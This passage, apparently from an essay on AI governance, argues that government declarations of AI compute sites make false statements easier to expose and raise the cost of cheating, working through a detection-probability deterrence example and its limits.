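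The proposed declaration would also be easier to prove false than the pledges on ships, because it names particular places and machines. If a country has declared three sites and answered "no" to having any others, and satellite analysts find a building elsewhere with 20 MW of cooling equipment, the building is either an ordinary facility that the government can easily explain or evidence of a false statement. Without a declaration, the building would not contradict anything the country had declared. The declaration wouldn't help analysts find the building, but it would give other governments a precise question to ask. Syria's false declaration gave inspectors such questions, though it didn't make the Syrian government answer them truthfully.

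A declaration can also deter cheating by raising the cost of getting caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows the rule from cryptography that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a government values a secret project at $20 billion and expects exposure to cost it $25 billion in sanctions and lost trade. It would be deterred only if the chance of getting caught was above 80%. If a signed declaration raised the cost to $50 billion, because other governments would punish the lie as well as the project, any chance above 40% would be enough.

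That calculation assumes that other governments would discover a false declaration in time and punish it, but their punishment of false declarations has often been slow. A government that expected its project to produce a decisive lead within eighteen months might not care about sanctions in the third year.

An unchecked declaration is poor evidence that no secret project exists, but it is still worth having if it is specific and someone can test parts of it. Chip exporters' records and intelligence would do more to expose a hidden project than extra detail about the sites a state has already listed.
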